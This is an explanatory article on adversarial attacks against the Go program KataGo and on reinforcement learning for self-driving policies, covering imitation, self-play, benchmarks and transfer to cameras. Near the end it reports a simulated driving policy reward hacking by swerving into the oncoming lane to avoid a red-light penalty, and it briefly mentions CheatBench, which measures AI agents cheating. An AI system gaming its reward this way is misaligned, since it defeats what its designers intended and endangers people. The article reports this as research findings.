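In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of its games against a new KataGo network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. It went on to win 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

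In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks from this programme and tried two defences of their own. The table's last column gives the total computation used to train the adversary as a share of that used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | Adversary wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation |
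|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network had trained on ring positions for about 17 months, including examples from two of Tseng's attacks, but it lost to an adversary that used a larger, more oblong ring. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without any ring. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then couldn't recapture because of the ko rule. The network's input includes the moves this rule forbids, so insufficient observations can't explain the mistake.

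For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, much like a league with one exploiter. With a little search, each new version of KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had trained on, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, used 5% as much computation as KataGo and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence helped. However, the defended version was weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of the games between them.

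The third defence changed the network's architecture to test whether it caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had proposed that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Their program won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it. That adversary had trained for much longer than the program, mostly against the original KataGo, so the result is weak evidence of how much computation an attack on transformers would need. But the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without any adaptation, so convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues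 suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and habits gives the program little incentive to explore unusual positions. They didn't test this by training a strong program without self-play, and the cause may lie in deep learning more generally.

### Would more search or more training be enough?

A program with unlimited search would make no mistakes, and even a practical amount of extra search helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move when searching with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

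However, these positions came from an early adversary that had trained against opponents using little search. The final adversary had trained against opponents using up to 131,072 visits, and its traps took more moves to complete. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, it captured the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from the final adversary's wins against it at one million visits, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The value network probably rates the position as winning for KataGo at every step before the capture, so the search's averages don't change until it reaches the capture itself.

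Attacking KataGo takes more compute the more it has trained, and Wang and colleagues think that enough training on adversarial positions might make attacks impractical. From a rough reading of their training curve, they guess that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days. But another year of training on ring positions clearly didn't remove the weakness. Between May 2023 and May 2024, KataGo's total training grew from about 25,900 to 41,500 GPU-days. Adapting the 2023 adversary took only about 290 more GPU-days, and its win rate at 4,096 visits was 75% against the new network, compared with 47% against the old one. This doesn't prove that KataGo had become easier to beat, because Wang and colleagues had stopped training the 2023 adversary early to meet a conference deadline.

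Defending against one known attack takes little computation, so the hard part is finding enough different attacks to train on. In the repeated training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that might reduce this computation by searching for varied situations in which a program fails, without training an adversary. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training a whole population of strategies, or using methods that aim directly at a Nash equilibrium, as DeepNash did in the board game Stratego. Another option is to let the program keep learning while opponents probe it. They tested none of these on Go.

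### KataGo in 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024, and KataGo has continued to develop since, so their win rates may not apply to current networks. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, uses KataGo 1.18.2 as a Go opponent, with a network of the same design as the December 2023 and May 2024 ones.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone head start, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need six stones, and that Shin said afterwards he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two. Press accounts describe a fight in the centre in the second game and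 careful territorial play in the third, and mention no ring attack. Shin needed two extra stones to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, whereas Pelrine had used the ring attack to beat an earlier KataGo bot that started nine stones ahead.

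## How is reinforcement learning used to train self-driving cars?

Engineers traditionally divide the software of a self-driving car into four parts. *Perception* turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. *Prediction* estimates where those objects will go next. *Planning* chooses a path for the car, and *control* converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking. At the junction without lights, perception finds the oncoming cars, prediction estimates when they will arrive, planning decides whether to wait or go, and control moves the car.

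A learned policy can replace one or more parts. Many research policies replace prediction and planning. They receive the object list and a map, and output either a path or steering and acceleration commands. An *end-to-end* policy also replaces perception and works from camera images.

This choice largely determines the cost of reinforcement learning, because the simulator has to produce whatever the policy observes. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, put the speed of simulators that draw realistic images at tens of frames per second. Their own simulator keeps track of objects but draws nothing, and computes 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one graphics processor. (An agent-step is one decision by one road user.)

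### Why imitation drifts

Behaviour cloning is still the dominant way to train end-to-end driving policies, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). Its main weakness is that small errors can compound once the policy is driving. If the policy steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the human drivers in the training recordings usually were, and the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The next action is therefore more likely to be wrong too, and may take the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

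An *open-loop* test can't reveal this, because it compares the policy's action with the human's at each recorded moment, then moves to the next recorded moment regardless of the policy's action. In a closed loop, the policy's errors affect the situations it faces next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast these errors can add up. Let ε be the fraction of the expert's own situations in which the policy chooses a different action, and T the number of steps in an episode. In closed loop, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as

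T²ε

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which means a mistake at every step. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, T, because an early mistake can spoil all the steps after it. A car that never recovered from its first error would take about 37 wrong actions on average in 100 steps, while it would average 1 if errors had no effect on later steps. The bound ignores constant factors, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

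Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert and clone its behaviour.
2. Let the cloned policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

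The policy now learns what to do near the kerb because it has been there and the expert has supplied the correction. Ignoring constants, the bound falls to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total number of mistakes if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small. With u = 1, the bound for 100 steps is 1 mistake instead of 100. But if one wrong action can make a crash unavoidable, u may be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears. The ε in this bound also differs from the earlier one because it measures errors in situations that the policy itself reaches, which may be harder than the expert's.

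Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games, including steering in a racing game. On a real road, DAgger's second step would have a half-trained policy drive a car. Reinforcement learning in a simulator avoids this danger and trains the policy in the situations it reaches, but the policy learns from a reward instead of the expert's answers.

### Waymo's combination of imitation and reward

Designing a reward for good driving is difficult, as the junction example showed. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study by researchers at Waymo, Google and Berkeley, kept the reward simple and left the rest to imitation. Their policy maximizes

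expected return + λ × average log π(a | s) over the recorded human actions

The second term is behaviour cloning, and λ sets its weight. The algorithm, BC-SAC, adds this term to the actor's objective in soft actor-critic and leaves the critic's training unchanged. Both terms guide the policy when the recordings contain many similar situations, but the reward has more influence when they contain few.

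The reward has two parts. The first is zero when the nearest vehicle is at least a metre away and falls with the distance below that, so a gap of 0.4 metres gives −0.6. The second is zero when the car is at least a metre inside the edge of the road and falls to −2 at a metre beyond it. Neither part rewards progress or comfort. A car that never moved on an empty road would lose nothing, so the incentive to drive has to come from the imitation term.

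The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving recorded by a fleet in San Francisco. Lu and colleagues split the data into ten-second segments and used 6.4 million of them for training. Since most segments are uneventful, they trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's existing planners would crash or nearly crash in each segment. They could then train and test on the hardest 1%, 10% or 50% of segments.

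On the hardest test segments, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than imitation alone and about 40% fewer than soft actor-critic alone. A segment counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road at least once. Soft actor-critic alone also swerved more and accelerated abruptly. When trained only on the hardest 1% of segments, BC-SAC still did well, but behaviour cloning got much worse because it needs many examples of ordinary driving to infer what people prefer.

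A 38% reduction still leaves 62 failures for every 100 with imitation alone. The result is also limited by the simulated traffic, because the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. If the car braked earlier than the original driver, the vehicle behind could drive into it. Short segments and the imitation term reduced this problem by keeping the car close to the recording, but a policy can't learn to negotiate with drivers who never respond to it.

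### Gigaflow: learning to drive by self-play

One way to make simulated traffic respond to the car being trained is to have the same policy control all of the traffic. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called Gigaflow and no human driving data.

Each simulated road user's task is to reach a series of random points on the map. It observes points along the nearby lanes and road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the size, position, direction and speed of nearby road users, but not their acceleration or where they want to go. The simulator adds noise to the road user's movements and to its knowledge of its own state, and hides some of its surroundings.

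Each road user is rewarded for reaching its goals and driving centred in its lane, and penalised for colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating or braking too sharply. The simulator draws the weights of these terms at random for each road user and includes them in that road user's own observation. A driver with a low weight on red lights often runs them, and a few drivers even go against the traffic. Road users can't see each other's weights, so the policy has to cope with cautious and reckless drivers without knowing in advance which is which. Gigaflow gets this variety from a single network, without training separate opponents as AlphaStar's league did.

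That network has about six million parameters and controls cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. It outputs actions without search. After training, engineers can change its driving style by setting the weights they want.

Gigaflow trains the policy with PPO and adds *advantage filtering*. As the policy improves, most of its experience is orderly driving in a straight line. The critic predicts the return of such driving accurately, so the advantages are close to zero and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Gigaflow discards up to 80% of the samples, those with advantages closest to zero, and uses its computation on moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

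The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on variations of eight synthetic maps. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, about ten thousand times the distance in Waymo's recordings, and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted rate of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000.

Some skills took most of this experience to learn. In one test, a blocked road forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million transitions, the simulated drivers left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, those in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion all of them merged reliably.

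### What Gigaflow's results measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the previous best result on each:

| Benchmark | Task | Other vehicles | Recorded problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of 1–3 km with scripted hazards | Rule-based | A third of infractions were gridlocks caused by the benchmark's own traffic |
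| nuPlan | 1,118 short scenes from real recordings | Rule-based, following the lane centre | 15 collisions |
| Waymax | 44,097 short scenes from Waymo's recordings | Rule-based, following recorded paths | 187 collisions |

The earlier record holders were each trained or hand-designed for a single benchmark, so one policy that beats all of them is strong evidence that self-play can generalize. The researchers' own analysis classified only five of the collisions in Waymax, and none in nuPlan, as both avoidable and the policy's fault. Many scenes, for example, began with two road users already overlapping.

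The scenes in these benchmarks come from human driving, but in nuPlan and Waymax a simple formula sets the speed of the other vehicles, so the paper's description of them as tests among human drivers is only partly true. The benchmarks also have different standards for good driving. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score doesn't take red lights into account.

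In Gigaflow's own simulator, the trained policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. The human figures differ by a factor of 33, so they depend heavily on the choice of roads and the definition of a crash.

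The 3 million km figure measures how rarely cautious copies of one policy get in each other's way in simulation, not how safely the policy would drive on a road. Every other road user was a copy of the same network, with its weights set to put safety first. The test used less random disturbance than training and let the policy act more often. The policy received object data directly from the simulator, so the figure leaves out perception errors, such as mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian. It also leaves out the behaviour of a physical car and people who are careless or have different habits. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that the policy would have to transfer to physical cars before anyone could make claims about real driving.

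Wu and colleagues at the company Applied Intuition also criticise the training world. Its maps are all variants of a few synthetic ones, every kind of road user follows the same physical model, and there are no construction zones, crash sites or jaywalkers. TerraZero adds these hazards to maps of real cities. Its policy also learned without human demonstrations, and it reached the top score on nuPlan's standard test and on InterPlan, a benchmark of rarer and more interactive situations. The real maps and added hazards probably helped, but the training method changed too, so the scores don't isolate their effect.

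### From object lists to cameras

An end-to-end policy has to learn from images, and running a large vision network at every step takes a great deal of compute when reinforcement learning needs billions of steps. Several groups in 2026 avoided this by training a small *teacher* policy on object lists and then transferring its behaviour to a *student* that uses cameras.

Rowe and colleagues do this with a simulator called Gigapixel and a method they call *self-play DAgger*:

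1. Train the teacher on object lists by self-play with PPO, much as in Gigaflow.
2. Let the student control every road user in a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes, lanes as strips and traffic lights as small spheres.
3. In the situations that the student reaches, copy the simulation and let the teacher drive in the copy. The teacher's path is the correct answer.
4. Train the student to output that path.
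5. Retrain only the student's perception on matching pairs of simulated and real images, and leave its planning unchanged.

The expert is now a program that can supply actions for any number of situations, and the half-trained student crashes only in simulation, so the practical obstacles to DAgger largely disappear. Gigapixel runs about 50,000 agent-steps per second on one graphics processor, which is slow compared with TerraZero but fast for a simulator that renders images.

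Rowe and colleagues tested the student on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with photorealistic scenes reconstructed from recordings. It scored 38.5 on average. The same planner design scored 35.7 when trained only on human driving and 38.1 when it also had extra simulated data. The student's lead over the planner trained only on human driving came almost entirely from scenes of medium difficulty, where it scored 51.9 against 34.6. The two were about level on hard scenes, and the student did worse on easy scenes (67.4 against 73.3) and extreme ones (21.6 against 32.5). The result on extreme scenes is surprising because self-play is supposed to help most with rare and dangerous situations.

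*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a driving system without simulated images. The researchers first trained a teacher, which received lists of objects, over 2.4 billion km of self-play. This took 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. They then froze the part of the teacher that chooses actions and trained a vision network to supply its input, using 1.83 million recorded moments that each had a camera image and an object list. The vision network learned to produce the same action probabilities from the image as the teacher produced from the list, and to treat scenes as similar when the teacher did. This took ten hours on eight processors.

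The method still needs recordings in which every image comes with a description of the scene, though it doesn't copy any human driver's path. Xiong and colleagues report that their policy equals or beats earlier end-to-end systems on HUGSIM. Because the policy chooses one action at a time instead of planning a path, they had to change how the benchmark calculates comfort and time to collision. The policy's scores are therefore not strictly comparable with Gigapixel's.

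Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, object to the teacher itself. If the teacher's object list includes a cyclist hidden behind a parked van, the teacher brakes for that van but drives past an identical van with nobody behind it. The two camera images look the same, so the student can't learn when to brake and instead learns a mixture of the two responses. A driver who can't see behind the van should slow down in both cases, but the teacher never demonstrates this because its object list already shows whether a cyclist is there.

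Yin and colleagues therefore used PPO to train a policy called Alberti by self-play, directly from simply drawn camera views and without a teacher. It learned to slow down where its view was blocked and speed up once the road was clear. It drove nearly as well as a version given object lists, and better on road layouts taken from Waymo's recordings. Training covered about 35 million km, roughly 2% of Gigaflow's distance. However, Alberti was trained only on coloured shapes, and Yin and colleagues leave real images to future work. Rowe and Xiong's student policies already work with real or photorealistic images, but they learned from a teacher instead of by self-play from their own camera views.

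### Does the other traffic need to learn?

Gigaflow combined self-play with an enormous amount of closed-loop practice, so its success doesn't show which mattered more. *DriveZero* (Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, compares training with and without self-play. Its policy, DriveRL, uses object lists and learned with PPO, starting from about 920,000 recorded nuPlan scenes. Without self-play, the policy controlled one car. In half the scenes the other traffic repeated its recorded movements, and in the other half most vehicles followed a rule that adjusted their speed to the gap ahead. In the self-play version, the policy also controlled up to ten of the other vehicles.

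| nuPlan test set | Other traffic | One learning car | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Recorded | 95.16 | 95.09 |
| Standard | Rule-based | 94.25 | 93.92 |
| Hard | Recorded | 89.97 | 90.04 |
| Hard | Rule-based | 89.18 | 88.96 |
| Random | Recorded | 94.50 | 95.04 |
| Random | Rule-based | 95.00 | 95.63 |
| Average | | 93.01 | 93.11 |

Self-play had no consistent advantage, doing better in three tests and worse in three. Three other self-play versions, with added disturbances or more varied training data, averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. The comparison is not a fair test of self-play's value on the road, because the benchmark's traffic is recorded or rule-based, the kind the single car had trained with. The self-play versions also had twice as many training updates as the single car but only a quarter as many simulated worlds.

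DriveRL also beat Gigaflow, 94.25 to 93.80, on the only nuPlan test for which *DriveZero* lists both scores. Gigaflow's score is arguably more impressive, because it had never trained on nuPlan scenes.

Another of Xiaomi's experiments shows that such scores may reveal little about safety. Adding a penalty for running red lights cut the policy's violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but lowered its score on all six tests by 1.2 to 3.1 points. A team choosing between the two policies by benchmark score would pick the one that runs more red lights. The version of DriveRL in the table does not include the penalty.

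The report's camera-based student, also called DriveZero, learned from paths that DriveRL drove. With extra simulated scenes in its training data, it scored 95.3 on a benchmark called NAVSIM, where the human drivers' own paths score 94.8. The humans did better at avoiding collisions (100 against 99.2), but the student scored higher overall, mainly because it was less hesitant and made faster progress (92.5 against 87.5).

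Results from a smaller version of the student show more clearly what reinforcement learning contributed. This version scored 93.92 when it learned from human paths and 93.61 when it learned from DriveRL's. The score rose to 94.41 only when DriveRL also demonstrated how to reach other destinations from the same scene. A recording contains only the route the human took, so the teacher's main advantage in this experiment was that it could demonstrate routes nobody had driven.

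### On public roads

The research policies from Waymo, Apple and Applied Intuition described here do not show what controls the cars that customers ride in. A company may use a published method, change it or never adopt it. Lu and colleagues used recordings from a real fleet, but BC-SAC drove only a simulated car.

In *DriveZero*, Xiaomi says it has put DriveRL on a small fleet and driven it in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. Xiaomi trained this version on its own recordings with self-play switched on. It says it used self-play because real drivers respond to the car, while recorded and rule-based ones don't, or not in the same way. This is plausible, but the report doesn't compare this version with the single-car version on the road. It also doesn't give the distance driven or say how often a person had to take over, so readers can't compare DriveRL's safety with that of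 human drivers.

In the fleet, separate modules detect objects, build the map and supply the route, and the learned policy plans the driving. The fleet doesn't use the camera-based student. To prepare the policy for errors from the modules, Xiaomi mixed real perception outputs into the training data and varied the simulated conditions widely, a technique called domain randomization that is standard for walking robots.

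In end-to-end systems, reinforcement learning usually plays a smaller part. Xiong and colleagues describe the standard method as training a policy to imitate many recordings of human driving, then fine-tuning it. The fine-tuning can be more imitation on selected examples, reinforcement learning against recorded paths, or reinforcement learning in a simulator that generates the sensor images. Only the last lets the policy experience the results of its own actions. So two companies could both truthfully say they use reinforcement learning when only one has trained its policy to recover from its own mistakes.

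## Why do driving policies fail among unfamiliar road users?

KataGo lost to the ring attack because its training opponents had never tried it. A driving policy can fail even when no one attacks it. Drivers compete for gaps and for the right to go first, but they all want to avoid a crash. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al., 2026) calls driving a *mixed-motive* game for this reason.

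A minimax policy in Go guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, so it can be chosen without knowing who the opponent is. A driver can't rely on a similar guarantee, because the best action depends on what other drivers expect, and several sets of expectations can each work well if everyone shares them.

### Two populations that crash when they meet

Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road, and each has to move to its own left or its own right. If they choose the same side, they pass and each gets a reward of 1. If they choose different sides, they crash and each gets −10:

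| | Other car goes left | Other car goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | +1 | −10 |
| Go right | −10 | +1 |

Suppose a policy trained by self-play starts with random weights that make it go right 52% of the time. Against a copy of itself, going right has an expected reward of 0.52 × 1 − 0.48 × 10 = −4.28, and going left has −4.72. Training therefore makes going right more likely, which increases the advantage of going right, until the policy always does so. A second run with a different random seed might start at 48% and end up always going left.

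Each population now earns the maximum reward among its own members, but a driver from one crashes whenever it meets a driver from the other. More self-play wouldn't help, because both populations are at a Nash equilibrium, where a driver who switched sides alone would crash. The reward is also the same for both conventions, so maximizing it doesn't favour the one that people use.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same split in a slightly more complex game. Ten simulated drivers moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another driver. Over 20 training runs, two incompatible conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. Adding 20 observations of an existing population to the training, two for each driver, was enough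 for the drivers to learn that population's convention. Behaviour cloning couldn't learn to drive well from so little data.

A real map shows which side to drive on, because every lane has a direction, but it gives less guidance on who goes first when two cars reach a narrow gap together. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested whether a self-play method depended on conventions of this kind by pairing policies trained from different random seeds. The method's gains persisted in these pairings and among replayed human drivers. Separately trained policies can therefore be compatible, but those trained with the same reward may share habits that people don't have.

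### Changing the traffic in a benchmark

Most driving benchmarks use a single kind of simulated traffic, so they can't show whether a policy depends on it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, which tests the same planners in several kinds of traffic. It uses 1,000 random scenes from Waymo's recordings and another 1,000 in which the recorded car had to interact most with others, for example by merging or turning across traffic. In each scene, the planner drives one car and a traffic model drives the other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements.

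A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on how well it follows the lane, how well it stays centred and how smoothly it drives. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the interactive scenes:

| Planner | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Cloned traffic | Replayed traffic | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic |
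|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (PPO) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
| Rule-based (PDM) | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Cloned (SMART) | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 34.9 | 21.5 |
| PDM and PPO combined | 59.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 64.0 | 47.6 |

The rule-based traffic is the same kind as nuPlan's. SMART, a network trained to imitate human driving, is used both as a planner and as traffic. The aggressive and cautious drivers come from one network trained by self-play with adjustable reward weights, as in Gigaflow.

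The self-play planner scored 59.5 in self-play traffic, 46.7 among rule-based drivers and 38.8 in replayed human traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training opponents. But PDM, which has no learned policy to overfit, also did worse in the same traffic, which weakens the scores as evidence of overfitting. Compared with self-play traffic, the self-play planner's score fell by 22% among rule-based drivers and 35% in replayed traffic, while PDM's fell by 17% and 29%. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from traffic that is harder for planners in general.

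Replayed traffic is hard partly because, as in the tests of BC-SAC, the other cars can't react. If the planner goes first where the recorded driver waited, the other car won't brake. A planner that behaves like the recorded driver avoids many of these conflicts, which may explain why SMART had its best result in replayed traffic, where it nearly matched the self-play planner. So 38.8 doesn't measure how well the planner would drive among people.

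A comparison during training gives better evidence of overfitting. Distelzweig and colleagues trained self-play planners for 100 billion agent-steps and tested them as training progressed. With a simple reward, the planner caused almost no collisions among copies of itself at any stage. Among rule-based drivers, which do react to it, it caused at least ten times as many, and the rate didn't fall steadily with more training. The gap between the two collision rates was even wider with a more detailed reward that included terms for comfort and lane-keeping.

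Cautious drivers can be as unfamiliar to a policy as aggressive ones. All four planners in the table did worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. Cars that hesitate can block the road, and a planner that waits for them may never reach its goal.

These results don't apply directly to Gigaflow, which varies its reward weights. The self-play planner in the table had a fixed reward for reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road. Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's varied weights a highly effective way to make self-play policies more general, but they object that the method needs a lot of training and that choosing the range of weights takes work. They tested their own varied-weight network as a planner only among rule-based drivers, so BehaviorBench doesn't measure how much of the gap varying the weights closes.

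Their alternative, in the last row of the table, combines PDM with the self-play planner. PDM generates 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds and predicts whether each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The car takes the best acceptable option. If there is none, the self-play policy suggests several actions, and the planner simulates each for one second before choosing. Simple rules therefore handle ordinary driving, and the learned policy is used only when they offer no acceptable option. On nuPlan's standard test, which consists mostly of routine driving, the combination scored 92.5, compared with 92.1 for PDM and 67.2 for the self-play policy alone. Its score still fell by 30% between self-play and replayed traffic. BehaviorBench also has no traffic lights or stop signs.

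### Gigaflow's method in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach for a car they eventually want to drive in Tartu, Estonia. They kept self-play with PPO and the randomly varied reward weights, but trained on a detailed map of the city, with 436 km of lanes, instead of synthetic maps. Their two networks have about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth of Gigaflow's. They also varied each simulated car's grip and its response to steering and acceleration, without showing these values to the policy. Policies trained without the varied steering and acceleration responses made no meaningful progress in CARLA, whose cars respond differently.

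On CARLA's standard test routes, the two Tartu networks scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. On Waymax they scored 93.6 and 96.4, closer to Gigaflow's 99.2. The gap may have several causes. Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps and the Tartu networks hadn't, which may be why they sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns. Larger networks made little difference in preliminary experiments, but Sisask and colleagues still list them, along with longer training, among their next steps.

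Some failures occurred because the policy relied on other drivers to cooperate. The car got stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenarios, in some cases because it had tried to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked, and then neither made room. In training, the oncoming car would have run the same policy and might have helped to clear the road, but CARLA's scripted car stayed where it was.

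The policy had also learned its own way of deciding who goes first. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the researchers didn't want the car to stop when nobody was coming, so they didn't penalize it for crossing a stop line. They then tested the policy in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Removing the stop lines from the policy's input changed the outcome of only one encounter.

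This arrangement works because both cars follow it. Human drivers would expect the car on the main road to keep going and the car on the side road to wait. The policy's behavior around pedestrians may have a similar weakness. When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the policy drove behind them in 71% of cases, stopped in 14%, and drove in front of them in 15%. Passing behind pedestrians was predictable in training because they followed fixed paths, but a real pedestrian who sees a car coming may slow down or turn back.

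Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, which does penalize running stop signs. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. Counting violations therefore overstates the danger.

### Driving around a red light

The Tartu networks ran many more red lights than Gigaflow in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 violations and found two causes, which counting violations would not distinguish.

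About 84% of the violations came from a mismatch between the rule the policy followed in training and the one the CARLA benchmark used. In training, a car lost reward if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red, so a car that had already crossed the line when the light changed wasn't penalized. CARLA counts that as a violation unless the car has fully entered the junction by the time the light turns red.

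The other 16% were *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The simulator represented a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy sometimes steered the car into that lane, around the line and into the junction without a penalty. This is much more dangerous than crossing the line slightly late, because the car is on the wrong side of the road while its light is red.

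Sisask and colleagues suggest closing this loophole with an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. They can't explain why Gigaflow had so few red-light violations, since it seems to have used a very similar reward. Failure to yield is harder to penalize, because they haven't found a general way for a program to determine whether a car has yielded. They propose teaching cars to yield by combining self-play with human driving data.

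### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried this combination. They first cloned a policy from 200 recordings of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes of driving. They then froze the cloned policy and used it as an anchor while training a new policy by self-play with PPO. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training minimizes

L = L_PPO + λ × average of Σₐ τ(a | o) log[τ(a | o) / π(a | o)]

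Here L_PPO is PPO's usual loss, τ is the cloned policy, π is the new one and o is what the car observes. The sum is the KL divergence between the two policies. It is zero if they give every action the same probability, and becomes very large if the new policy almost never does something the cloned one often does. The average is taken over situations the new policy reaches by itself, so the KL term still affects training in situations that aren't in the recordings.

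The passing game shows why a little data can be enough. If the cloned policy goes right 90% of the time, a new policy that goes right only 10% of the time has a KL divergence of 1.76 from it. With λ = 0.075, the value in the experiments, this adds 0.13 to the loss, while a new policy that also goes right 90% of the time adds nothing. Both conventions earn the same reward, so this small difference can determine which one the new policy learns. The cloned policy doesn't have to drive well, because the new policy learns the rest through self-play.

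The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. Policies trained by plain self-play had at-fault collisions in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.7% when training also used 30 minutes of human data. The collisions were also less severe. For a policy with an anchor, 2.0% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for policies without one.

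However, with human data, the car left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6% without it. The share of scenes completed without a collision or leaving the road therefore hardly changed, rising from 96.7% to 96.8%. Human data also reduced at-fault collisions less when other cars could react. On 200 especially interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate fell from 4.9% to 2.6% in replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% in rule-based traffic, where other cars could react.

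Part of the improvement may come from driving more slowly rather than from learning how people give way. The policy trained with plain self-play finished episodes in 3.8 seconds on average, because discounting makes earlier rewards worth more. With the anchor, episodes took 6.4 seconds, and the videos show larger following distances and more yielding. A reward that penalized harsh driving might also have slowed the policy, but the experiments didn't test Gigaflow's more detailed reward.

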